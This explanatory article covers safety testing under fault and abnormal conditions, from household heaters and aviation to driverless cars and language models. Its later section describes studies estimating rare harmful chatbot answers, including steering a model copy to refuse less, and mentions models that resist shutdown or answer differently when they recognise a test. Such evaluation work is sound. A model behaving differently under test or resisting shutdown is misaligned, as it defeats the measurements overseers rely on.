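# Testing safety-relevant systems under abnormal and malfunction conditions

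## What are abnormal and malfunction conditions, and why do they need tests of their own?

Safety engineers test a product under abnormal and malfunction conditions by deliberately breaking a component, feeding in a wrong input or changing the surroundings, and then watching what the product does. More familiar tests check that the product does its job when everything is working. Both kinds of test apply to anything that can hurt people when it goes wrong, from kitchen appliances and medical devices to driverless cars and AI systems.

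An electric room heater shows why abnormal conditions need their own tests. Its thermostat switches the heating element off when the room reaches the chosen temperature and on again when the room cools. A second switch, the thermal cut-out, opens the circuit if the heater itself gets dangerously hot, for example because the thermostat's contacts have welded shut or someone has dropped a coat over the grille. In normal use, the cut-out never operates. If its contacts were stuck together when it left the factory, the heater would still warm the room, draw the right current and hold the right temperature. A tester could run it for a thousand hours without finding the fault, because a working cut-out and a faulty one behave identically as long as the heater stays cool enough. To tell them apart, the tester has to disable the thermostat or cover the grille.

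The cut-out is a protective function, meaning one that acts only when something goes wrong. Relief valves and emergency stops are others, and so is the watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its program hangs. A test of typical operation does not exercise the parts that exist for untypical operation. This has an awkward consequence: the better the rest of the product is, the less an ordinary test reveals about its protection. If the program never hangs during testing, nobody has seen the watchdog do anything, and it may not even be switched on. (How little a clean record proves about rare failures in general is a separate, statistical matter.)

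### The conditions and their names

| Term | Meaning | Example with the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Use as intended, with all parts working and inputs and surroundings within the expected range | The heater stands in a living room, clear of the furniture |
| Abnormal condition | Surroundings, inputs or use outside the usual range, though every part may still work | A curtain blows across the grille |
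| Foreseeable misuse | Use that the maker did not intend but could have expected | Somebody dries wet towels on the heater |
| Single-fault condition | One part or protective measure has failed, and the product must still be safe | The thermostat sticks in the "on" position |
| Latent fault | A fault that stays hidden because normal operation never calls on the failed part | The cut-out is dead and nobody knows |
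| Common-cause failure | Several parts fail together for one reason, so that a backup fails with the thing it backs up | One power surge welds the contacts of both thermostat and cut-out |

"Malfunction" is the everyday word for the failure of a system or part to do its job.

Industries use these terms differently. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), the International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard for medical devices, defines "normal condition" as the state in which all means of protection against hazards are intact. By that definition, a heater with a dead cut-out is not in normal condition, even if it seems normal to its owner. CertifiGroup's *Understanding the Abnormal Operations Test* (2017), a guide from a product-safety consultancy, uses "abnormal" and "fault" interchangeably and counts a blocked vent as a fault. IEC (2025), a technical report on the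 safety of electronic equipment, lists tests for normal, abnormal and single-fault conditions separately. The separation is worth keeping because a curtain over a heater's grille is dangerous even when no part has failed.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), limits the misuse it covers by excluding deliberate alterations to a system and use intended to cause harm. It divides the rest into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse weakens a protection, as when a driver who is supposed to be watching the road falls asleep. Much like the dead cut-out, the sleeping driver has no effect until the car behaves incorrectly.

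A latent fault can greatly increase the risk of overheating, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that each year the thermostat sticks in one heater in a thousand and, independently, the cut-out dies in one heater in a thousand. If somebody checks every cut-out at the start of each year and replaces the dead ones, on average one in 2,000 is dead at any moment, and roughly one heater in two million per year overheats with nothing to stop it. If nobody ever checks, dead cut-outs accumulate until, in the tenth year, nearly one in a hundred is dead and about one heater in 100,000 overheats with nothing to stop it, some twenty times as many. If a wiring mistake at the factory leaves every cut-out dead from the start, the rate is one in a thousand per year, because every stuck thermostat leads to overheating. The heaters in all these cases look the same on an ordinary test bench.

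This is why it matters whether anyone finds the first fault before a second occurs. Intertek's *Single Fault Condition* (2011), a testing company's commentary on the IEC medical standard, lists detection of the initial fault during the device's expected service life among the criteria for acceptable safety. Another criterion is a single protective measure with a negligible probability of failure.

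### From fault to failure

Engineers' standard account of how a hidden defect becomes visible harm is a chain from fault to error to failure. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues described this chain in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

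In the heater, the thermostat's welded contacts are the fault. On a cold morning they make no difference, since the element should be on anyway, and Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant. When the room reaches the chosen temperature, the circuit should open but stays closed, which is an error. If nothing intervenes, the casing overheats and scorches the carpet, which is a failure. The cut-out prevents that failure if it opens the circuit in time.

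The chain repeats from one level to the next. The thermostat's failure is a fault in the heater that contains it. The same holds between separate systems. When a sensor sends a wrong reading to a computer, the sensor's failure is an external fault for the computer, which can then go wrong even though nothing inside it is defective.

The first difficulty for a tester is that a dormant fault becomes active only under a particular input or circumstance. Avižienis and colleagues point out that most of the faults remaining in large, complex software depend on combinations of internal state and external requests that rarely occur and are very hard to reproduce. Ordinary tests use common combinations, so they tend to leave in place the faults that only rare combinations activate.

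Protection can also hide the need for repair. IEC defines a self-resetting thermal cut-out as one that restores the current automatically once the relevant part has cooled. If a heater with one of these has a stuck thermostat, the cut-out opens, the heater cools, the cut-out closes, and the room stays warm, perhaps a bit too warm. The heater seems to the owner to be working, but the cut-out is now its only protection and is doing the thermostat's job many times a day. Avižienis and colleagues call this effect masking and warn that it can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of backup. Their remedy is to detect the error as well as compensate for it, so that somebody learns that the first protection has failed.

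### Broken parts, design errors and functional insufficiency

Systems go wrong for several kinds of reason, and each calls for a different search.

Random hardware faults have physical causes, such as worn contacts, aging insulation, and radiation or power surges that disturb a circuit. They affect individual units at unpredictable times. A spare is useful because, if two identical components fail independently, the second will usually still be working when the first fails.

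Design errors are mistakes that people make in development, and they are present in every copy. Here an identical spare is worth very little. Two computers that run the same faulty program on the same input will usually produce the same wrong answer, which is a common-cause failure. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly distinguish backups of identical design, which can cope with physical faults, from backups that separate teams design separately, which a reproducible design fault requires. (Identical backups can sometimes cope with intermittent software faults, since running the program again may avoid the unlucky combination that activated them.)

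Functional insufficiency is unsafe behaviour that occurs with no broken part, because the design or the trained model cannot handle the situation. One of ISO's examples is an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The camera, computer and brakes all work, but the system cannot recognise that sign in those circumstances. ISO calls the circumstances that expose such a weakness a triggering condition.

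Several weaknesses may have to coincide before anyone gets hurt. ISO describes a car whose driving assistant steers wrongly under one triggering condition and whose driver-monitoring camera misses an inattentive driver under another. In this example, harm requires both conditions to be present while the driver is inattentive. A long test drive could include each of these circumstances separately and end without incident, and an inspection afterwards would find no faulty components.

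Functional insufficiency is arguably a form of design error. ISO acknowledges that it could be interpreted as a kind of systematic fault, and Avižienis and colleagues say that when a system complies with its specification but still behaves unacceptably, the specification is faulty. A separate term is still useful in practice. ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in car electronics, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it. An engineer who looks only for deviations will miss a function that works exactly as intended but is dangerous on a road its designers did not consider.

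This matters most for trained models, which are software whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples instead of rules written by a programmer. If a trained model labels a pedestrian at dusk as a lamp post, every parameter may still hold the value that training gave it, and the processor may be calculating correctly. In that case, a check for damaged memory finds nothing, and a spare copy of the model makes the same mistake. There may be no single line of code to correct, and nobody wrote a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. ISO says that its examples of the problem, such as failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, are particularly relevant to machine learning.

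This also weakens one of the tester's most useful tools, the parts list. CertifiGroup describes engineers who review an appliance's circuit diagram and then try component failures one at a time, as open circuits and as short circuits. The work is tedious but finite. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with known ways of failing, so the tester has to vary the situations in which the model is tested, and there is no obvious limit to how many are possible. The model still needs the older tests as well, because it runs on hardware that can break and takes inputs from other systems that can fail.

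### Four questions for a tester

A tester can ask whether a product works, whether it detects that something has gone wrong, whether it then reaches a safe state, and how bad the harm is if it does not. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. For example, the heater with the dead cut-out works well but has no second defence.

Detecting faults is difficult because the detector can fail too. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that come with a warning signal from those that do not, and they observe that a detecting mechanism can go wrong either by raising a false alarm or by staying silent when function is lost. A test that checks only whether the alarm sounds in an emergency will miss frequent false alarms, which can lead people to disconnect the alarm.

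The safe state depends on the product. A heater's safe state is "off". For a driverless car at speed, cutting the power in the middle lane may be worse than the original problem, so ISO uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a state that reduces the risk when the car cannot complete its trip. For a ventilator that keeps a patient breathing, stopping is dangerous. IEC's medical standard covers such cases under "essential performance", the performance without which the risk becomes unacceptable.

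A system can do well on the question about harm even when it does badly on all the others. IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and some tests assess severity almost entirely. In the appliance tests that CertifiGroup describes, the tester stands the product on tissue paper, drapes it in cheesecloth and applies the fault. The product passes if neither the paper nor the cloth chars or discolours and the electrical insulation still holds afterwards, even if the product has burned out inside and will never work again.

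Testing a product in ordinary operation shows only whether it works. To answer the other questions, testers often rely on fault injection, which means putting a fault into a system on purpose to see how it responds. In CertifiGroup's electrical version, the tester runs wires from a component to a knife switch, lets the product operate normally and then throws the switch. A programmer can do something similar by killing a running task or corrupting a value in memory. According to Intertek, the medical rules also allow a theoretical simulation of the failure where a physical test is impractical. Stress testing is a broader term for any test under conditions harsher or rarer than typical use, including faults. All of these methods share the weakness that somebody has to choose the faults and conditions. Avižienis and colleagues note that a specification can be defective because its writers left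 out a class of faults. A test plan based on that specification may well have the same gap.

Pre-deployment testing happens before a developer sells a system, releases it or puts it into service. Post-hoc enforcement means the recalls, fines, bans and liability that follow once a defect or a harm has come to light. A tester can throw the knife switch on any working day, but a recall can't happen until somebody learns of the defect. If the defect is a dead cut-out, they may not learn of it until the thermostat sticks.

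## Why does a clean record in typical operation say little about rare failures?

A test without failures puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, and the limit is usually much higher than people expect. Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every trial and that no trial influences the next. A trial can be an hour of operation, a mile of driving or one question to a chatbot. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can work out how large p could be before such a run became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the largest p that the record leaves open is the solution of

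(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The 95% describes the procedure. Whatever a system's true failure rate is, a tester who works this way will set the limit below it at most one time in twenty. Where the true rate lies under the limit, the clean record cannot show. It may be zero, or it may be only just under 3/n. (If there has been one failure in the n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.)

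The target for aviation's most critical systems is roughly one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one unit or 342 years for a thousand units running side by side.

A chatbot collects trials much faster, but it has far more chances to fail. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and gets no harmful answers. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 harmful answers a day at 10 million queries a day. To lower that upper limit to one a day, the developer would need to run 30 million prompts without a harmful answer, which is as many as the chatbot receives in three days.

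### One failure in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what such targets mean for testing flight-control programs. They treat failures as random, even though a program given the same input in the same state returns the same output, because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable sequence and occasionally an input activates a fault.

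Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours. With one copy of the system on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. With ten copies, about as many as they thought anyone could afford, it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. Even then, one failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate. The calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that testing is even harder without this assumption, because the tester must estimate the rate separately for each stage of the mission.

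They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to track how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs and extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

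The other shortcut is to test faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli exclude such systems because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity. But slow systems exist, so their argument is compatible with Ashmore (2014). *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

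Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a Bayesian method, in which an engineer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls the result for commercial aviation. The limited flying before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence people already had in the one-in-a-billion figure.

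Suppose an engineer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of s more failure-free hours is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million. That starting belief is too pessimistic for a carefully engineered product, and Strigini says that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. But then most of the confidence comes from the precautions, and someone has to justify it on grounds other than the operating record.

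Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap, fast computers can now simulate very extensive testing. That leaves other doubts, such as whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the "oracle", the mechanism that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. They also say that other authors wrongly cited their earlier paper as setting fixed limits on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What is feasible depends on the system, the budget and the level of confidence. By the rule of three, a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands needs 30,000 demands without a failure, which may be manageable for a simple protection system on a simulator.

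### Miles without a death

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. They used the equation behind the rule of three, and 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

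This is a best case because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do kill people at about the human rate, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. More common kinds of harm require far less driving. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough evidence that the cars match that rate. A clean record can therefore be good evidence about injuries but nearly worthless as evidence about deaths.

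The calculation assumes that each mile carries the same risk, whatever happened on the mile before. It also treats the human death rate as a known number, and that rate covers motorcycles and heavy trucks as well as cars. The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would cut the required distance to about 64 million miles.

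The fleet of 100 cars has drawn the sharpest criticism. In the exchange that includes Strigini's post, the software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 110 driving days. Jones's arithmetic is right, but Strigini answered that it concerns a different decision. Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether test drives can justify putting a car on the market, and that decision has already been made by the time 100,000 of them are carrying the public.

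Strigini accepts that the inference has a different weakness. It is valid only if the car and its use stay the same, and in practice they don't. If the maker changes the driving software at 200 million miles, the new version's record strictly starts again at zero, unless there is independent reason to believe that the change has not made the car more dangerous. The same applies when the car moves from dry suburbs to a city with snow.

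### Protection that nobody calls on

The rule of three applies to trials. For a protective function, a trial is an occasion when something has gone wrong and the protection has to act, which engineers call a demand. If the pressure in a tank stays normal for ten years, its relief valve has had no trials in that time. To show from demands alone that the valve fails less than once in a hundred demands, its owner would need 300 demands without a failure, which would take 3,000 years at one demand every ten years.

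Plant operators therefore create demands of their own. In a proof test, a technician periodically makes the protection act, to find out whether it has a latent fault, and repairs it if it has. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give the usual formula for what this achieves. Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and technicians test every T hours. At time t after the last test, the probability that the protection is dead is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as that is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average over the interval is

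average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Green and Bell work through a protection system with 1.6 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give an average of 0.007, or one failure in about 140 demands. With a test every ten years the average is 0.07, or one in 14. (At that length the approximation is starting to overstate the risk a little, and the exact figure is 0.067.)

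The formula assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault, but often it does not. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give the example of fire detectors on an offshore platform. Starting a fire to test them would be dangerous, so technicians use a safer substitute, which may miss a fault that a real fire would expose. Green and Bell add that technicians may not check whether the thin pipe that carries pressure to a sensor is blocked, or may see a valve move without confirming that it closes completely. Backups can also obscure a test's result. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a shutdown valve that two separate control systems can close, each through its own solenoid. If the valve closes during a test, technicians cannot always tell whether both solenoids worked or only one.

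Engineers express this as proof test coverage, the share of hidden faults that a test would reveal. The faults it misses accumulate until somebody overhauls or replaces the equipment. For a component that averages one hidden dangerous failure per 10 million hours and is tested yearly, Green and Bell calculate an average failure probability of 0.00044 if the test is perfect. After ten years, the figure is 0.00083 at 90% coverage, nearly double, and 0.0024 at 50% coverage.

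More frequent testing also has drawbacks. A proof test can introduce faults, through wear or because a technician makes a mistake when putting the system back into service. Many tests also stop production, and Lundteigen and Rausand observe that this gives operators a reason to test less often.

### Testing inside the condition

A proof test works because the technician doesn't wait for the emergency. The same idea applies to any rare condition, and it is easiest to see if the risk is split in two:

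probability of harm = probability of the condition × probability of harm given the condition

Strictly, there is one such product for every condition, including normal operation, and the total risk is their sum.

If the heater's thermostat sticks once in a thousand heater-years and its cut-out is dead one time in 2,000, unprotected overheating will occur once in two million heater-years. To support that figure from ordinary use alone, the maker would need six million heater-years without such a failure. But a tester can disable the thermostat on purpose. If 6,000 heaters tested this way all shut themselves off safely, the chance of harm once a thermostat has stuck is, by the rule of three, below one in 2,000. Creating the fault on purpose reduces the sample needed by a factor of a thousand, because in ordinary use the fault occurs only once in a thousand heater-years.

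The bench tests contain no information at all about how often thermostats stick in people's homes. That number needs separate evidence, such as repair records, a wear test on the contacts, or 3,000 heater-years without a stuck thermostat. If thermostats really stick ten times as often as the maker believes, the risk is ten times higher, though every bench result stays exactly as it was. (The confidence levels don't carry over unchanged, either. Two limits that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with only about 90%.)

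Good frequency data already exist for some conditions, such as snow, which weather services record. It is harder to estimate how often an unusual combination of sensor faults will occur, and the frequency of a deliberate attack depends on what the attacker wants and knows. Testers can still learn what happens in those conditions. To calculate the overall risk, however, they have to wait for frequency data or multiply by a guessed frequency, which they should state is a guess.

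A test also has to resemble real conditions in the respects that matter, and the tester may not know which those are. The standard test for immunity to electromagnetic interference, the disturbance of electronics by radio waves, sparks and the like, exposes equipment to a radio signal whose strength varies a thousand times a second. In *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?*, Armstrong and Pissoort (2019) report two weaknesses that this test missed and engineers found by accident. In both cases, the equipment withstood the standard signal at 100 volts per metre, but tolerated no more than 0.01 volts per metre when the signal varied at the circuit's own operating frequency.

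Testing every possible input is impractical even for a small digital system. Armstrong and Pissoort imagine one with four 8-bit sensor inputs and 16 on-off switches. It has 2⁴⁸ possible input combinations, and testing each one for a ten-millionth of a second would take 326 days. Repeating that for every frequency step in just one range of interference would take about two centuries. Testers also cannot safely infer the untested results by interpolation, because software that handles two neighbouring inputs correctly may still fail on one between them.

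### Reaching rare failures sooner

DNV (2026), a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, observes that when failures are rare, most of a standard testing budget can go to uneventful scenarios. Simulation lets testers choose which scenarios to run, but it is difficult to do this without losing track of how likely each one is in reality.

Importance sampling solves this by deliberately oversampling the dangerous cases and then giving each one less weight. Suppose a simulated car meets a certain kind of glare on one trip in 10,000 and crashes on a tenth of those trips, and suppose it never crashes otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 trips. In 1,000 ordinary simulated trips, the tester will almost certainly see no crash and estimate the rate as zero. If the tester puts glare into half of the 1,000 trips instead, about 50 of them will end in a crash. Each crash then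 counts with a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the test:

weight = (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000

Fifty crashes, each with a weight of 0.0002, add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives 0.00001, the correct crash rate per trip. The estimate's typical error is about 14%, and ordinary sampling would need about five million trips to be as accurate.

The example works neatly because all the crashes happen in glare. The sample also contains 500 trips without glare, and if they are all clean, the rule of three only limits the crash rate on such trips to 3 in 500. A single crash on one of these trips would carry a weight of about 2 and make the estimate 200 times larger. Importance sampling therefore gives a precise figure for the dangers the tester thought to oversample, but the figure can look just as precise when there is another danger that the tester did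 not oversample. The weights also depend on the real frequency of glare, which, as before, has to come from outside the test.

Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search for dangerous cases. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision. At each moment of a simulated flight, the algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or a turn by the other aircraft. It gains points when the flight ends in a failure or comes close to one, and loses points for improbable disturbances. Over many runs, this reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, leads the search towards the most probable ways for the system to fail. The method gives engineers concrete examples of failures to study and fix, but it doesn't give them a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may simply have missed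 them.

Feng and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. Nearly all driving is uneventful and gives a learning algorithm little to learn from, so they kept only the critical moments in the training data. Because they knew how probable each manoeuvre was in ordinary traffic, they could weight the resulting crashes to estimate the ordinary crash rate. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual traffic. By their account, the method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times less driving than ordinary testing. At a factor of 10,000, the 275 million miles would become 27,500. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of how people ordinarily drive. The estimate also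 concerns crashes with other traffic, so it would not cover a failed sensor or a flooded road unless someone added those to the simulation.

### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually pick each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so a model can refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and comply the next time. A tester who collects only one answer per question will usually miss such a rare failure.

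Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such a tester misses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models trained to refuse them, and used no tricks to get around the refusals. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

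| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 draws per request, even a judge that is rarely wrong may have mislabeled some of these cases. The gap is still too large to ignore, and one answer per request does not reliably predict which model is worse over many draws. The larger Llama model did slightly better than Qwen with few samples per request, but worse with more than about a thousand.

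Testers have to estimate both the probability of a harmful answer to a given query and how that probability varies across all the queries that users will send, most of which they have never seen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the second in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, because a model can refuse two queries in testing even though one has a one in a hundred chance of producing the behaviour and the other has a one in a billion chance. The method starts with a few hundred test queries and an elicitation probability p for each. The tester converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and keeps the ten highest scores.

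The next step uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution. If that is right, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises linearly with the logarithm of n. The tester fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected after release.

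Some invented figures show what such a line means. Here −ln p halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Worst query out of | −ln p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

A tester with 1,000 queries would probably never see a harmful answer, yet the trend in the first two rows suggests that the next hundred thousand queries include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in seven.

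To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two 2024 Claude models and their untuned versions, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Some missed by much more, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk, which can falsely reassure a developer, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

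Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, as a stand-in for harm, because a computer can calculate that probability in a single step. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers to 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts held up there too, and were right three times out of four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though those answers may differ from what a model does when it is free to act.

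A developer should consider the combined risk across all queries as well as the risk from the worst one. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single query looks alarming. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of about a factor of 20 when they started from 1,000 queries.

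Finding p for each query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce this computation, in four steps.

1. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes it less inclined to refuse.
2. They pull the copy back towards the original, for instance by letting the original take over after the first few words, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.
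3. They draw answers from the copy and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
4. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the copy's, and average over all the answers drawn.

The unsafe copy serves the same purpose here as the glare in the earlier example. The method's estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could measure a probability of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would find no examples 95% of the time. Some of the published estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, which 10,000 brute-force answers cannot confirm.

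Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one phrasing of a dangerous request therefore learns little about how the model responds to others. Estimates over many phrasings did predict the worst case among phrasings held back from the analysis. But the phrasings were split at random, so versions of the same request will usually have ended up in both groups. Real users' requests are unlikely to match the tested ones so closely.

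Both methods extrapolate from evaluation queries to deployment queries by assuming that the two come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they study changes only in the number of queries, not in their nature. In deployment, attackers adapt to the model, ordinary users find new uses for it, and a model that recognises tests may answer differently outside them. Their largest simulated deployment also had only 500,000 queries, while a popular chatbot receives billions. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic after release and updating the forecast as queries arrive. This removes much of the guesswork about what users will send, but users are already exposed to any failures the forecast missed.

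## How do industrial safety regimes test for faults and abnormal conditions?

Most mature safety regimes examine conditions well beyond typical operation. They differ in how much they break on purpose and how much they only analyse on paper, depending largely on how expensive or dangerous the damage would be. A testing company can destroy a dozen room heaters in a week. Engineers won't try out every failure of an airliner in flight or melt the core of a working power reactor, so they calculate most of the consequences and test the components they can risk destroying.

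### Household appliances

IEC 60335-1 is the international safety standard for household appliances, and countries such as India and Malaysia have adopted it word for word. Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2015), which reproduces the 2010 text, gives makers a general duty to prevent, as far as is practicable, fire, dangerous mechanical damage and electric shock resulting from "abnormal or careless operation". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2024), which reproduces the 2020 text, specifies a long series of tests for that duty.

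To test a heater, the tester first restricts the escape of heat and runs the appliance at 0.85 times its rated power, then at 1.24 times. The lower power can be the more demanding test, because a heater that runs slightly cooler may scorch its surroundings without tripping its cut-out. Next, the tester returns to the normal set-up and short-circuits the thermostat. If several controls limit the temperature, the tester shorts each in turn.

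Each test lasts until the temperature settles or a cut-out that does not reset itself opens the circuit. The fuses in the house wiring do not count as protection. If the heating element burns out and ends the test early, the tester normally repeats the test on a second heater, where the same part has to burn out again to confirm that it fails reliably and not by chance.

To test a motor, the tester locks the shaft and leaves the power on. The test lasts 30 seconds for a hand-held appliance, five minutes for an appliance that people normally attend, and until the temperature settles for anything else. For electronics, the tester works through a list of faults one at a time, disconnecting a component, shorting two of its terminals, or bridging an insulating gap that is too narrow. A microprocessor is too complicated for this, so the tester considers every output signal that an internal fault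 could produce, but may ignore those that can be shown to be unlikely.

Some tests check whether an appliance's protection would work in practice. If safety depends on a small fuse, the tester replaces it with an ammeter and measures the current during the fault. If the current is at least 2.75 times the fuse's rating, the tester can assume the fuse would blow. If it is below 2.1 times the rating, the tester bypasses the fuse, and the appliance has to be safe without it. In another test, the tester removes any backup battery and lowers the supply voltage until the processor stops responding. When full voltage returns, the appliance must either continue from the same point in its cycle or wait for someone to restart it.

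The standard also covers a failed cut-out, provided it is electronic. The tester introduces a fault into the protective circuit, either before the appliance starts or at whichever later moment gives the worst result. If the appliance no longer runs, the fault is no longer hidden, so the test ends. If it still runs, it completes a normal cycle and the tester then repeats the original abnormal test, such as the short-circuited thermostat. The appliance then has two faults at once, whereas Electronic Design's *The Impact of EN 60335 on Electrical Appliance Safety* notes that the standards for computers and medical devices require safety only after single faults. The article adds that the number of possible combinations grows quickly, so engineers have to judge which ones to try.

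Testers rely on a mechanical cut-out's certificate instead of putting it through this procedure. According to CertifiGroup, they bypass any uncertified thermostat or temperature limiter in every test and do not count the bypass as the one permitted fault.

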